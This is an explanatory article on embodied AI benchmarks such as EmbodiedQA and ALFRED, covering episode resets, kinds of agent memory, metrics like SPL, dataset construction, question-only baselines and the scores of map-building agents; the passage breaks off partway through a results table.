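# Embodied instruction-following and question-answering benchmarks such as ALFRED and EmbodiedQA, and the limits of single-episode testing

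## Episodes, resets and kinds of memory

Embodied benchmarks test programs that perceive and act from within a place, usually a simulated home. *Embodied Question Answering* (Das, Datta and colleagues, 2017) introduced EmbodiedQA, in which an agent starts at a random point in a house and must move around to answer a question such as what colour the car is. *ALFRED* (Shridhar, Han and colleagues, 2019) has the agent carry out household instructions, such as rinsing a mug and putting it in the coffee maker. Both consist of many separate tasks, and the agent normally begins each one with no memory of the others.

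Suppose someone asks a household robot, in a house it has never entered, what colour the mug on the kitchen counter is. The robot tries a bedroom, finds the kitchen and answers that the mug is blue. A minute later it is told to fetch the mug. A useful robot would go straight back to the counter, but in a single-episode test the two requests are unrelated tasks, and between them the robot loses everything it stored on the first trip: the route, the images of the kitchen, and the mug's position and colour. It keeps only what it learned in training, such as what mugs look like and which rooms tend to contain them. It therefore searches the house again, and the first request has no effect on its score for the second.

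### The agent and the episode

An embodied agent is a program that perceives and acts from a position inside a physical or simulated place. *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (Deitke, Batra and colleagues, 2022) contrasts these agents' tasks with passive ones like image classification, where the program's output does not affect its next input. An embodied agent that turns left gets a different image from one that turns right.

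Those images are egocentric, meaning that they come from the agent's own camera and show only what is in front of it. The EmbodiedQA agent has one colour camera and a few movements. *Revisiting EmbodiedQA* (2019) specifies that it has no access to a map, its own coordinates or the arrangement of rooms and objects. Researchers call this partial observability: the agent's current input leaves out facts that bear on its task. In ALFRED, Shridhar and colleagues produced the model solutions with a planner that had complete information about every object, whereas the agent under test works from camera images alone. Partial observability makes memory useful, because an agent with a complete and current list of objects and positions would gain nothing from remembering where the mug was.

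The rule by which an agent chooses its next action is its policy. Because one image seldom settles what to do, most policies also use some summary of what came before. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, write this in two lines for recurrent networks, which update a stored internal state at every step:

h_{t+1} = f_θ(h_t, o_t)

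a_t ~ π_θ(· | o_t, h_t)

Here o_t is the observation at step t, h_t the stored state, a_t the action, and θ the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The first line updates the stored state, and the second gives the action. In an ordinary test θ stays fixed while h_t changes from step to step, so an agent can adapt to a house without further training.

An episode is one run of a benchmark, from a starting state until the agent stops or reaches a set limit. In *Habitat* (Savva, Kadian and colleagues, 2019), a navigation episode is specified by the scene, the agent's starting position and orientation, and the goal. The agent has 500 actions and must issue a stop command within 0.2 metres of the goal. An ALFRED episode ends when the agent issues its stop action, exceeds 1,000 steps or causes more than 10 failed actions, such as bumping into walls. *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation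 Agents* (Anderson, Chang and colleagues, 2018) recommended a stop command for all navigation tests because an agent could otherwise earn credit by wandering past the goal without recognising it.

Three simulators provide most of the environments in these early benchmarks. House3D, used by EmbodiedQA, turns computer-designed house models into spaces where an agent can move without passing through walls or objects. AI2-THOR, used by ALFRED, has 120 kitchens, bathrooms, bedrooms and living rooms with objects that the agent can pick up, open, slice, clean and heat. Habitat is faster and can render scans of real buildings at several thousand frames per second.

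### Resetting the world and resetting the agent

A reset can apply to the world or to the agent's memory. Resetting the world returns the environment to a starting state, with the agent at a starting position, the fridge door shut and the mug back on the counter. Resetting the agent's memory clears its stored state and leaves the environment unchanged.

The software resets the environment and the agent separately. According to *Env*, the documentation for Gymnasium, a widely used reinforcement-learning interface, the reset function returns the environment to an initial state and does nothing to the agent. Habitat has two reset functions. The one in AI Habitat's *Env class* resets the environment and returns the first observations, while the one in AI Habitat's *Agent class* belongs to the agent and is called by the benchmark before each new episode. BEHAVIOR, a benchmark of household activities,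 also requires each entrant's agent to have its own reset function, according to BEHAVIOR's *Training and Evaluating Agents*. Whoever writes the agent's reset function decides what it erases. If it erases nothing, the agent keeps its memory in the next episode, even though the benchmark still counts the episodes as separate.

In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) reset the agent's physical state between episodes but kept its memory, which was the network's stored state. The agent ran several episodes in a randomly generated maze with a hidden target. The maze and the target's location stayed the same across these episodes, and the agent lost its memory only when it moved to a new maze. The best strategy was therefore to explore efficiently in the first episode and use what it had found in the later ones. Li and colleagues describe the same arrangement formally, with the end of an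 episode re-initialising the physical state s_t and preserving the memory h_t.

The world also doesn't have to reset between tasks, even if the robot's memory does. A robot could leave the mug in the sink, lose its memory, and then be asked for a mug that is no longer on the counter. *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* (2021) objects that common benchmarks assume an "oracle reset", whereas in a real building somebody has to put things back by hand or engineer a mechanism to do it.

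Researchers normally run ALFRED and EmbodiedQA with both the world and the agent's memory reset between episodes, which simplifies evaluation. But the way a benchmark resets its world also affects how useful a retained memory would be. For each ALFRED task in a given kitchen, Shridhar and colleagues generated three demonstrations, each with the agent and the objects in randomly chosen locations. If an agent kept its memory from one of these episodes to the next, its remembered position for the fridge would still be right, but its position for the mug would quite possibly be wrong.

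### Four places where past experience can sit

A robot that fetches the mug quickly may be drawing on experience stored in any of four places.

| Place | How experience gets there | In the case of the mug | After a memory reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained weights | Training before the test | Mugs are often in kitchens | Unchanged |
| Within-episode memory | The agent's own observations during the current task | The bedroom just visited had no mug | Gone |
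| Carried memory | The agent's own observations during earlier tasks in the same environment | The mug was on the counter at the first request | Gone |
| Supplied history | A recording that the benchmark provides | Someone else's video tour shows the mug | Available again if the benchmark provides it again |

Weights usually hold general knowledge. Das and colleagues give the example of an agent that heads for the garage to find a car, as a person would in a stranger's house. Weights can also hold knowledge of one building, since some protocols that Anderson and colleagues reviewed gave agents days or weeks of training in the test scene.

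Researchers use "long-term memory" for both within-episode memory and carried memory, so a claim that an agent has it does not establish that anything survives from one task to the next. Das and colleagues use it for the running count an agent needs to say how many bedrooms a house has, which it can discard once it has answered. *Iterative Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Krantz, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) uses it for the maps that physical robots build up iteratively. *Unraveling the Complexity of Memory in RL Agents* (Cherepanov, Kachaev and colleagues, 2024) defines it by the agent's context length, the number of past steps it can process at once. On this definition, an agent that can process 100 steps needs long-term memory to use something it observed 300 steps ago, even within the same episode.

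Cherepanov and colleagues warn that loose use of the word "memory" leads to mistaken conclusions about what agents can do. They separate declarative memory, for facts used within a single episode of a single environment, from procedural memory, for skills reused across several episodes or environments. The mug example fits this scheme badly. The mug's position is a fact about one house, but the formal definition would class a robot's use of that fact at the second request as procedural memory, because the second request is a separate episode. For questions about learning from experience in one home, it is clearer to ask whether the information came from the current task or an earlier one.

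Memory carried between episodes can take many forms. In *Dream to Recall* (2025), where agents follow spoken-style route instructions, it is a bank that grows with each episode and holds the instruction, the part of the building observed so far, the images and the actions taken. Researchers can test whether such a store helps by using a memory-erased control, which runs the same agent on the same tasks but deletes its carried memory between them. *Remember Less, Adapt Longer* (2026) reports a comparison of this sort on repeated attempts at one maze map. An agent with a compact summary memory reached more goals when it kept its memory than when the researchers wiped it. Two variants of another design, Memo, did worse when they kept their memory, falling to a few goals per measurement window while their wiped versions stayed near their early level. The researchers had only point estimates and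 treat the comparison as descriptive, but it shows that an agent can keep a memory without benefiting from it.

In another experiment from the same work, the summary-memory agent kept its memory when the layout changed. It got through a door in 34% of the later layouts and then did so again. A version without memory found a door in 72% of them but could not repeat its success. Information remembered from the previous layout may have misdirected the search, although the experiment does not show which information was responsible.

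Supplied history differs from carried memory because someone or something other than the agent collected it. Anderson and colleagues describe a regime in which a person or an automated explorer records a trip through the building and the agent receives the recording before it starts. Success then shows that the agent can use a record, but not that it would have gathered a useful one itself. In another regime they describe, the agent explores on its own up to a fixed distance, such as 500 or 1,000 metres, before the scored task begins. The agent gathers this experience itself, but during an exploration phase rather than earlier work. For all such cases, they recommend that researchers measure and report how much exposure the agent had to the test environment beforehand.

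A compact notation keeps track of what the agent has when a task starts. Cai, Janga and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Episodic Evaluation*, a study of question answering with and without resets, write q_i for the i-th question, m for the agent's memory and τ_i for its trajectory, the course it takes through the task. In a single-episode test,

τ_i ~ π(q_i, m_0), with m_0 = ∅,

so that every task begins with an empty memory. In a sequential test,

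τ_{i+1} ~ π(q_{i+1}, m_i),

where m_i is the memory as it stood at the end of task i. For the robot, q_1 is the question about the colour and q_2 the order to fetch the mug. (Cai and colleagues use the notation for questions only, but it works equally well for instructions.) The single-episode robot approaches the second request with m_0 and the sequential robot with m_1, which may contain the mug's position. Within-episode memory appears in both cases, as the change from the memory at the start of a task to the memory at its end. The weights θ are the same throughout.

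### Seen and unseen environments

Benchmarks usually report separate scores for "seen" environments, which were used to train the model, and "unseen" ones, which were not. ALFRED's training set covers 108 of the 120 scenes. Its seen test set uses 107 of those scenes with new demonstrations and instructions, and its unseen test set uses 8 scenes that are not in the training set. The remaining 4 are for validation, which developers use to choose between versions of a model.

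An agent in a single-episode test starts with m_0 = ∅ in both seen and unseen kitchens, so it has no memory of a "seen" kitchen and any advantage it has there must come through θ. A gap between the seen and unseen scores is evidence about how well training generalises to new rooms, but not about whether the agent can use what it found on an earlier visit.

A building can also count as unseen when the agent already knows it, because "unseen" means absent from training. Krantz and colleagues built sequences of up to 100 instructions in unseen buildings and let the agent keep its memory from one instruction to the next. Late in a sequence, the agent may have been through much of the building. The robot in the opening case is in the same position at the second request, because it has just been in the unseen house.

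### Success rate and SPL

The success rate is the share of tasks completed according to the benchmark's rule, and these rules differ. Savva and colleagues require a stop within 0.2 metres of the goal. *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026) gives 3 metres as the usual threshold for agents that follow route instructions. ALFRED checks whether the right objects are in the right places and states at the end, and question-answering benchmarks measure the share of correct answers. A 60% success rate on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence of how an agent would do on another.

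Success rate also ignores effort. A robot that searches every room before it finds the mug scores as well as one that goes directly. To correct for this, Anderson and colleagues proposed success weighted by path length, or SPL:

SPL = (1/N) Σ S_i · l_i / max(p_i, l_i)

N is the number of episodes. S_i is 1 if episode i succeeds and 0 if it fails, l_i is the length of the shortest path from start to goal, and p_i is the length of the path the agent took. Suppose the shortest path to the mug is 6 metres and the robot covers 15 metres before stopping beside it. That episode scores 6/15 = 0.4. If the robot fails a second episode, its success rate over the two is 0.5 and its SPL is (0.4 + 0)/2 = 0.2.

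SPL compares the agent's path with the shortest one, which an agent new to an environment can rarely match because it has to look around. Anderson and colleagues therefore expected 0.5 to be a good score in reasonably complex environments that the agent had not seen before. SPL can also show a benefit of memory kept between episodes that the success rate misses. A robot that finds the mug on both trips has a success rate of 100% with or without memory, but if it remembers which counter the mug was on, its SPL for the second trip can approach 1. ALFRED also lowers scores for inefficiency, but it counts actions instead of metres and compares them with the expert demonstration, which is generally efficient but not guaranteed to be the shortest solution.

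*ObjectNav Revisited* (2020) recommends SPL but describes its known faults. An agent can turn on the spot indefinitely without lowering its score, because SPL counts only distance travelled, not turns. The all-or-nothing success term makes averages noisy. A detour of a given length lowers the score more on a short route than on a long one, so SPL scores are not comparable between sets of episodes whose shortest paths differ much in length. A test of memory should therefore use the same tasks and starting points for runs with and without memory.

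## EmbodiedQA: answering a question in an unfamiliar house

In an EmbodiedQA episode, the agent starts at a random point in a simulated house and receives a question such as "What room is the piano located in?" It can step forward by up to 25 centimetres, turn 9 degrees left or right, or stop. It must rely on its own camera, and Das and colleagues did not let it explore the house beforehand. When it stops, or after 100 actions, a separate part of the program picks one of 172 colours, rooms or objects as the answer, and the episode ends.

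### How the questions are generated

The houses come from SUNCG, a collection of more than 45,000 home layouts that people drew with an online interior-design tool. SUNCG labels the rooms and objects in each house, so Das and colleagues could generate questions and answers automatically by running short programs over the labels. The program for the piano question is

select(objects) → unique(objects) → query(location)

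The first function lists every object in the house. The second keeps only objects that occur once, because a question about a piano could have two right answers in a house with two pianos. The third puts each remaining object into the template "What room is the ... located in?", and the answer comes from the labels. A question about the sofa in the living room needs a longer program, which first finds rooms that occur once and then objects that occur once in them.

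Das and colleagues defined nine question templates but used only four in the released dataset, EQA v1. The four cover which room an object is in, what colour an object is, what colour an object in a named room is, and what is on, above, below or next to an object. Each question has a single target object, so software can compute the shortest path to it as a training demonstration. One omitted template covers the number of rooms of a given kind, such as bedrooms, which can require the agent to explore the whole house.

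Some questions are too easy to guess. Refrigerators are almost always in kitchens, so an agent could answer "What room is the refrigerator located in?" without moving. To remove such questions, Das and colleagues collected the answers to each question across all houses and measured how evenly they were spread, using normalized entropy. The usual definition is

H = −(Σ p_i log p_i) / log k

where p_i is the share of houses in which answer i is correct and k is the number of possible answers. H is 0 if the answer is always the same and 1 if all answers are equally common. They dropped every question with H below 0.5, along with questions that occurred in fewer than four houses, where the estimate would be unreliable.

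With a threshold of 0.5, answers can still be easy to guess. A question with two possible answers passes even if one of them is correct in 89% of houses.

| Split | Houses | Questions | Distinct questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 643 | 4,246 | 147 |
| Validation | 67 | 506 | 104 |
| Test | 57 | 529 | 105 |

No house appears in more than one split, so every test house is new to the agent. Das and colleagues report an average of about six questions per house, and the average for the test houses works out to about nine. They never ask these questions in sequence, and the agent starts each one with an empty memory.

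### The agent and its training

The original agent, called PACMAN, has a vision network, a question encoder, a navigator and an answering module. The navigator is divided into a planner, which chooses a direction, and a controller, which decides how long to keep going:

a_t, h_t ← PLNR(h_{t−1}, I_t, Q, a_{t−1})

c ← CTRL(h_t, a_t, I)

At each decision, the planner takes its previous state h_{t−1}, the current image I_t, the encoded question Q and its previous action, and outputs a new action and an updated state. The controller then receives each new image I and outputs 1 to repeat the action or 0 to return control to the planner. It must return control after at most five steps. The planner therefore makes a few decisions to cross a room instead of dozens.

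The answering module uses only the last five images the agent saw. It compares each image with the question, gives more weight to closer matches, and combines the weighted images with the question to choose an answer. Earlier images can affect the answer only by influencing where the agent went.

Das and colleagues first trained the navigator to imitate shortest paths. They started it 10 steps from the target and moved the start 10 steps further back in each round. They trained the answering module separately, on images from the same paths. Because this training covered only shortest paths, it didn't prepare either part for the navigator's mistakes. In a second stage, they froze the answering module and trained the navigator by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 5 for stopping and answering correctly and a small reward for each step towards the target.

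### Results, and what "memory helps" means

Under the task definition, the agent can start anywhere in the house, but the reported tests start it 10, 30 or 50 actions from the target. These distances are short because many of the actions are small turns. Adding the reported progress to the final distance gives starting distances of roughly 0.6, 1.7 and 2.9 metres.

| Navigator | Final distance to target, in metres (10 / 30 / 50 actions) | Closest distance reached, in metres |
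|---|---|---|
| No recurrent memory, question withheld | 2.09 / 2.72 / 3.14 | 0.29 / 1.01 / 1.82 |
| Recurrent memory, question withheld | 1.75 / 2.37 / 2.90 | 0.34 / 1.06 / 2.05 |
| No recurrent memory, question given | 1.58 / 2.27 / 2.89 | 0.31 / 1.09 / 1.96 |
| Recurrent memory, question given | 1.13 / 2.23 / 2.89 | 0.28 / 0.97 / 1.91 |
| PACMAN, imitation only | 0.46 / 1.50 / 2.74 | 0.42 / 1.42 / 2.63 |
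| PACMAN, with reinforcement learning | 1.67 / 2.19 / 2.86 | 0.24 / 0.93 / 1.94 |

PACMAN trained by imitation finished closest to the target, but when it started 50 actions away, it got only 12 centimetres nearer. With reinforcement learning, it explored more and passed closer to the target, but often kept walking. On a subset of the test questions, people steering the agent remotely finished an average of 0.81 metres from the target and were in the right room 86% of the time.

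Das and colleagues reported the agent's average rank for the correct answer among 172 candidates, where 1 is perfect. The two PACMAN versions scored between 2.99 and 3.25. Images from the shortest path gave 3.21, so ideal navigation did not help much. Das and colleagues suggest that the shortest path takes the agent right up to the object but doesn't necessarily give it a good view.

*Embodied Question Answering* also concludes that "memory helps", because the simple navigators with recurrent memory mostly finished nearer the target than those that saw only the last five images. That memory builds up within a single episode, over at most 100 actions on one question, and no agent in the comparison got a second question in the same house. The finding is therefore not evidence that an agent benefits from remembering an earlier visit.

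It is also weak evidence about memory within the episode. The navigators with recurrent memory could stop, and did in 68–80% of episodes, but the others had no stop action and kept moving until the limit. An agent that cannot stop will often walk past the target and finish further away, whatever it remembers. The navigators without recurrent memory got slightly closer to the target at their nearest point than those with it when the question was withheld, and slightly less close when the question was given. But this measure favors navigators that cannot stop, because a longer walk gives more chances to pass near the target.

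In *Embodied Question Answering in Photorealistic Environments with Point Cloud Perception*, Wijmans, Datta and colleagues (2019) found a clearer benefit from memory, but partly because memory let the navigator count its steps, which has little to do with remembering a house. A navigator with memory but no vision did very well on distance to the target because it learned after how many steps routes in the training data usually turned or ended.

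### Answering without seeing the house

*Blindfold Baselines for Embodied QA* (2018) tested programs that receive only the question, to find out how much the answers depended on the house. One program averages numerical representations of the question's words and feeds the result to a simple classifier. A simpler one finds the same question in the training set and gives its most common answer there, which was right 48.45% of the time. Always giving the most common answer in the whole dataset scored only 17.15%, so the programs were relying on the usual answers to particular questions. They could do this because all but 6 of the 933 test questions also occurred in training.

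These tests used an enlarged release of EQA v1, with 7,190 training questions and longer distances to the target. The three starting points are 0.94, 5.39 and 11.01 metres away. *Revisiting EmbodiedQA* compiles the published scores and adds a simple baseline, a single recurrent navigator trained jointly with the answering module and without reinforcement learning.

| Method | Correct answers from 10 / 30 / 50 actions away | Metres gained towards target from 50 actions away |
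|---|---|---|
| Question only, word-averaging classifier | 50.3% / 50.3% / 50.3% | −0.44 |
| PACMAN, with reinforcement learning | 50.2% / 42.3% / 40.8% | 1.51 |
| Neural Modular Control, a 2018 successor to PACMAN | 53.6% / 46.2% / 44.3% | 1.70 |
| Simple baseline | 52.9% / 48.0% / 47.3% | 2.36 |
| Simple baseline after calibration in the test houses | 52.2% / 48.9% / 48.8% | 3.39 |

When agents started 30 or 50 actions from the target object, none that navigated by sight answered as accurately as the classifier that was given no images of the house. Accuracy on EQA v1 is therefore poor evidence that an agent found the object and answered by looking at it, and even weaker evidence that it remembered anything.

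*Revisiting EmbodiedQA* replies that researchers should score navigation alongside accuracy. In one of its examples, PACMAN answers correctly while still far from the target, which a distance measure would reveal. This is reasonable, but the navigation scores have a similar weakness. Wijmans and colleagues point out that the standard procedure places the agent at a random point, moves it along the shortest path until it is the required distance from the target, and then gives it control. By then the agent is usually facing the right way. On their own dataset, a navigator that only moved forward and one that moved at random were both hard to beat.

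Thomason, Gordon and Bisk (2018), in *Shifting the Baseline*, removed one input at a time from the EmbodiedQA agent. Without the question, the navigator matched or beat the complete version on five of six distance measures, so the agent made little use of the question to decide where to go. The answering module, by contrast, benefited from both inputs, scoring 64.0% with the question and images from the ideal path, against 48.8% with the question alone and 44.2% with the images alone. Vision therefore helps on EQA v1 when the agent gets a good view, although the *Blindfold* experiments found a smaller gain, with 55.9–56.5% for answering modules that had ideal paths. The agents' main problem was that they seldom reached such a view by themselves.

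The last row of the table comes closest to a test of whether earlier experience in the same house helps. Before the scored questions, the researchers placed five unfamiliar objects, such as a mailbox and a tripod, in each test house. They generated questions about the objects' colours and trained the navigator further on the shortest paths to the objects. After this training, the agent got about a metre closer to its targets when it started 50 actions away, but its accuracy rose by only 1.5 percentage points. The training updated the agent's weights in a separate phase before scoring, and the agent still kept nothing from one scored question to the next.

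Checks of this kind are now common in tests of vision-language models. *SAW-Bench* (2026) includes a "Blind LLM" baseline that receives only the text. Results vary widely between benchmarks. In *HumanVQA* (2026), models answered 49–60% of questions correctly without the image and 57–94% with it. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), removing the images and video cut GPT-6 Astra's score from 53.6% to 6.6%. A memory-erased control similarly tests how much a score depends on memory.

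### IQA, Matterport and questions with several targets

*IQA*, by Gordon, Kembhavi and colleagues (2017), appeared at about the same time as EmbodiedQA and introduced a version of the task in which the agent can open and close things. To answer "Is there lettuce in the fridge?" it has to find the fridge and open it. The dataset, IQUAD V1, has more than 75,000 questions about whether an object is present, how many there are, or whether one object is in or on another. The questions are set in 30 AI2-THOR kitchens, 25 for training and 5 for testing. Gordon and colleagues balanced the dataset so that, for each question, every possible answer is correct in some arrangements of the objects. The balancing worked, since a model given only the questions scored exactly at chance when Thomason and colleagues tested it.

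Gordon and colleagues' agent builds a map of the room as it goes, recording at each location which objects it has detected, whether the floor is free and whether it has already looked there. This lets it use something it saw hundreds of steps earlier. In unseen kitchens it correctly answered 68% of presence questions (chance is 50%), 30% of counting questions (chance is 25%) and 59% of location questions (chance is 50%). A comparison agent with an ordinary recurrent state stayed at chance even when the simulator identified the objects in view for it. Gordon and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the map. But their agent also fell to chance when they removed a training signal about which actions were possible, so the map was not sufficient on its own. In a small sample, people scored 80–90% and needed far fewer actions.

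The agent keeps its map for only one question, and keeping it longer would be of limited use in IQUAD V1. The dataset has 384 questions for each of its five test kitchens, but the movable objects are arranged differently for each question. As with ALFRED, a retained map would be reliable only for the fixtures.

Wijmans and colleagues moved EmbodiedQA from synthetic houses to Matterport3D, a set of scans of real homes. Their version is much smaller, with 1,136 questions in 83 homes, but its test is harder in one respect because the homes can contain objects the agent has never seen. In EQA v1, the object models in the test houses also appear in training. Seeing the house gave a modest advantage here too. On the validation questions, with ideal navigation, the best answering module scored 46.2%, compared with 38.3% for the best question-only model.

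*Multi-Target Embodied Question Answering* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) uses the SUNCG houses again but with questions that compare two or more things. To answer "Is the dresser in the bedroom bigger than the oven in the kitchen?", an agent has to find the dresser and retain information about it until it reaches the oven. The dataset has 19,287 yes-or-no questions in 588 houses. Because only two answers are possible, Yu and colleagues raised the entropy threshold from 0.5 to 0.9, which limits the more common answer to about 68% of cases. Question-only models scored between 48% and 54% on the dataset, and Yu and colleagues cite these scores as addressing the concern that the blindfold result had raised about EQA v1.

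The best agent reached 61.45%, with 72% on questions that needed short routes and 55% on those that needed long ones. Yu and colleagues also tested how the agent should store what it sees. They led it along the ideal path and had one answering network process every image in order. That network scored 52%, about the same as guessing. When the agent instead stored information only when it judged that it had found a target, it scored 70%. This result is better evidence for within-episode memory than the original navigation results, because the question cannot be answered from the last view alone. It also suggests that choosing what to store matters a lot.

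More recent agents answer questions with general vision-language models. *FAST-EQA* (2026) keeps a limited set of images while it explores, then gives them to GPT-4o with the question and asks it to reason step by step. An image from early in the search can contribute directly to the answer, which was impossible with PACMAN's five-image window. The images still come from the current search. Only later benchmarks ask several questions in sequence in one place.

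### Whether the original houses are still available

Rerunning EQA v1 requires the SUNCG houses, and their status is uncertain. Planner 5D, the company behind the design tool, sued Princeton University and Facebook in 2019. It claimed that the data had been wrongfully taken, according to Futurism's *Finders Keepers* (2019). GitHub users noticed that SUNCG had gone offline, then found it at a new Princeton address and linked to news of the lawsuit. Planner 5D dropped the case in May 2025 after a settlement, according to Yuan's *Planner 5D drops US copyright case against Meta, Princeton following settlement* (2025).

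The end of the lawsuit does not by itself give researchers permission to use the SUNCG houses, and it is unclear whether an official download still exists. Anyone who wants to rerun EQA v1, or to ask its questions in sequence, would have to settle both points first. The same is true of the multi-target dataset, which uses the same houses. IQUAD V1 and the Matterport version do not depend on SUNCG.

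## ALFRED: carrying out household instructions

An EmbodiedQA agent moves through a house without changing it, but an ALFRED agent has to pick things up, open cupboards, and slice and heat food. Some of these changes are permanent. Shridhar and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to clean an apple and put it in the fridge. If it slices the only apple in the room, it can no longer complete the task. The demonstrations average 50 actions, so the agent also has to keep track of what it has already done.

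### One task, step by step

One ALFRED task has the goal "Put a hot potato slice on the counter." The agent normally also receives step-by-step instructions written by a person in ordinary English, such as "Walk to the coffee maker on the right" (from another task). To complete the potato task, the agent might find and pick up a knife, slice a potato, put the knife down, carry a slice to the microwave, heat it, and put it on a counter.

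The agent can take 13 actions. Five move the agent or its camera: move ahead, rotate left, rotate right, look up and look down. Seven act on objects: pick up, put, open, close, switch on, switch off and slice. The last, stop, ends the episode.

For each action on an object, the agent must also identify the object with a mask, which marks the pixels in its current image that it takes to be the object. The simulator selects the object whose true outline best overlaps the mask. An agent that correctly decides to pick up the potato but marks the counter underneath will fail. Shridhar and colleagues consider this more realistic than letting the agent choose "potato" from a list, which treats the problem of locating the object as solved.

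An attempt to pick up the counter also counts towards the limit of 10 failed actions, which applies alongside the limit of 1,000 steps.

### How the potato task is scored

The potato task has four goal conditions, which the simulator checks at the end of the episode:

1. There is a slice of potato.
2. A potato slice is hot.
3. A potato slice is on a counter.
4. The same slice is both hot and on a counter.

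If the agent slices the potato and puts a cold slice on the counter, it meets the first and third conditions and gets a goal-condition score of 2/4, or 50%. If it heats one slice but puts a different one on the counter, it gets 75%. Task success is 0 in both cases because it requires every condition. Neither score depends on which potato or counter the agent uses, or on the route it takes.

A path-weighted version of each score works like SPL, but counts actions:

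p = s · L* / max(L*, L)

Here s is the original score, L* is the number of actions in the expert demonstration, and L is the number the agent took. If the expert needed 50 actions and the agent succeeds in 100, its path-weighted task success is 0.5. An agent that has to search for the knife will usually lose some credit, because the expert didn't need to search.

### The data

ALFRED has 8,055 demonstrations and 25,743 language directives, each with a goal sentence and step-by-step instructions. In the simplest of its seven task types, the agent moves one object to a given place. In others it moves two objects of the same kind, moves an object inside a movable container, or cleans, heats or cools an object before putting it somewhere. In the seventh, it examines an object under a lamp. Each of the four room types has 30 scenes.

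A set of parameters, such as heating, a potato, a counter top and kitchen number 8, defines each task. Shridhar and colleagues used 2,685 such sets, with three demonstrations for each. The objects' starting positions vary between the three but stay plausible, so a fork can start in a drawer but an apple cannot.

Crowd workers watched a video of each ALFRED demonstration, divided into stages, and wrote an instruction for each stage and a sentence summarising the goal. At least three people described each demonstration, and other workers compared the descriptions to find any that didn't match. ALFRED's language is therefore more varied than EmbodiedQA's template questions.

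### The 2019 baselines

The first agent combined a vision network with a recurrent network that chose the next action and mask, and it learned by imitating the demonstrations. The best version was also trained to estimate how much of the task it had finished, using two extra training signals called progress monitors. The table gives scores on the test sets.

| Agent | Task success, seen / unseen | Goal-condition success, seen / unseen |
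|---|---|---|
| No language | 0.2% / 0.2% | 5.0% / 6.6% |
| No vision | 0.0% / 0.2% | 3.9% / 6.6% |
| Goal sentence only | 0.1% / 0.2% | 5.0% / 6.9% |
| Step-by-step instructions only | 2.7% / 0.5% | 8.2% / 7.2% |
| Vision and all language | 2.1% / 0.5% | 7.4% / 7.1% |
| Vision and all language, with progress monitors | 4.0% / 0.4% | 9.4% / 7.0% |
| People | – / 91.0% | – / 94.5% |

Shridhar and colleagues conclude that agents need both vision and language to complete ALFRED tasks. Agents lacking either one almost never succeeded. In EQA v1, by contrast, a program that never saw the house could answer about half the questions. But in unseen rooms, the complete ALFRED agent finished only about six of 1,529 tasks (0.4%), compared with about three for the agents that lacked vision or language. These results are therefore weak evidence that it made good use of either in a new room.

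The partial scores came largely from patterns learned in training. The agent without language met some conditions by handling familiar kinds of object. The agent without vision followed the written directions and used memorised masks for objects such as microwaves, which tend to be in the middle of the image.

Shridhar and colleagues also tested individual stages, or sub-goals, by moving the agent along the expert's path to the start of a sub-goal and then letting it continue by itself. With progress monitors, its path-weighted success averaged 68% in seen validation rooms and 46% in unseen ones. Tasks have 7.5 sub-goals on average, and if each were an independent trial at these rates, an agent would complete about 6% of tasks in seen rooms and 0.3% in unseen ones. This calculation is rough because the averages weight every type of sub-goal equally, but it comes close to the actual results.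 Moderate error rates at each stage are therefore enough to explain why the agent almost never finished a task.

The human score comes from five participants who had practised with the simulator and then each carried out 20 tasks from the unseen test set, under the same restrictions as the agents. That test set has only 8 scenes, so at least 12 of each person's 20 tasks took place in a room they had already worked in. Unlike the agents, the participants could remember from earlier tasks where the fridge and the microwave were, even if other objects had moved. The human score is therefore not a strict single-episode result, although the experiment doesn't show how much this memory helped.

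### Agents that build a map during the task

Scores rose slowly at first. In an early ALFRED challenge, 17 submissions raised the success rate in unseen rooms from 0.4% to 4.5%. Valts Blukis and colleagues won the 2021 challenge with HLSM, an agent that built a map of the room and the objects in it as it worked. FILM and many later agents also built such maps.

These agents divide the work between several modules. A language module turns the instructions into a list of sub-goals, such as picking up a knife and then slicing a potato. At each step, a vision module identifies the objects in the camera image, estimates how far away they are, and adds them to a top-down map of the room. A planner then finds a route across the map to the next object. Because the map includes objects that are no longer in view, the agent can go back to a microwave it passed on the way to the knife.

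If the next object is not on the map yet, the agent has to search for it. According to *RePlan-Bot* (Gong, Sun and colleagues, 2026), FILM and a 2023 agent called CAPEAM use a network that divides the map into an 8-by-8 grid and predicts which part is most likely to contain the object. This is too coarse for small or hidden things. RePlan-Bot's map has separate layers for different heights and numbers each piece of furniture. A language model suggests where the object might be, such as in a cabinet, and the agent checks the cabinets one by one, recording which it has visited. In one example it finds a sponge this way, whereas CAPEAM opens a single cabinet and moves on. The average benefit is modest, however. Removing this search method lowered RePlan-Bot's success rate in unseen rooms from 47.6% to 45.9%.

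In *ESCAPE*, Qian, He and colleagues (2026) report a much larger effect for the map itself. Their agent divides the room into a grid of 100 by 100 cells, each 25 centimetres wide, the length of one step. Each cell holds 256 numbers describing what the agent has found there. At every step, the agent updates its previous map with the current image. When they removed the component that retrieves and updates the previous map, success in unseen validation rooms fell from 61.3% to 27.2%, and the path-weighted score fell from 38.1% to 9.5%. That component also passes information between neighbouring cells, so the loss of memory may not account for the whole drop.

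This memory persists only from step to step within a task, although Qian and colleagues call it "persistent" and "episodic". During training, the correct map at each step contained the objects that had come into view since the demonstration began. The agent therefore learned to start every task with an empty map, and it discards the map when the task ends, even if the next task is in the same kitchen.

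An agent can also keep its record in words. *AtomTree* (Zhai, Sha and Li, 2026) uses a language model to break the goal into smaller steps as the task proceeds. The model gets a list of the objects seen so far and a list of past actions with their outcomes. Without these lists, it would have no record of whether a lettuce had already been washed and might plan to wash it again. Adding the lists raised the success rate from 24.7% to 40.2% in unseen validation rooms. The lists also cover only the current task.

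The table shows how test scores have changed. Most come from the comparison by Qian and colleagues.

| Agent | Year published | Builds a map | Test success, seen / unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original baseline | 2019 | No | 4.0% / 0.4% |
| E.T. | 2021 | No | 38.4% / 8.6% |
| ABP | 2021 | No | 44.6% / 15.4% |
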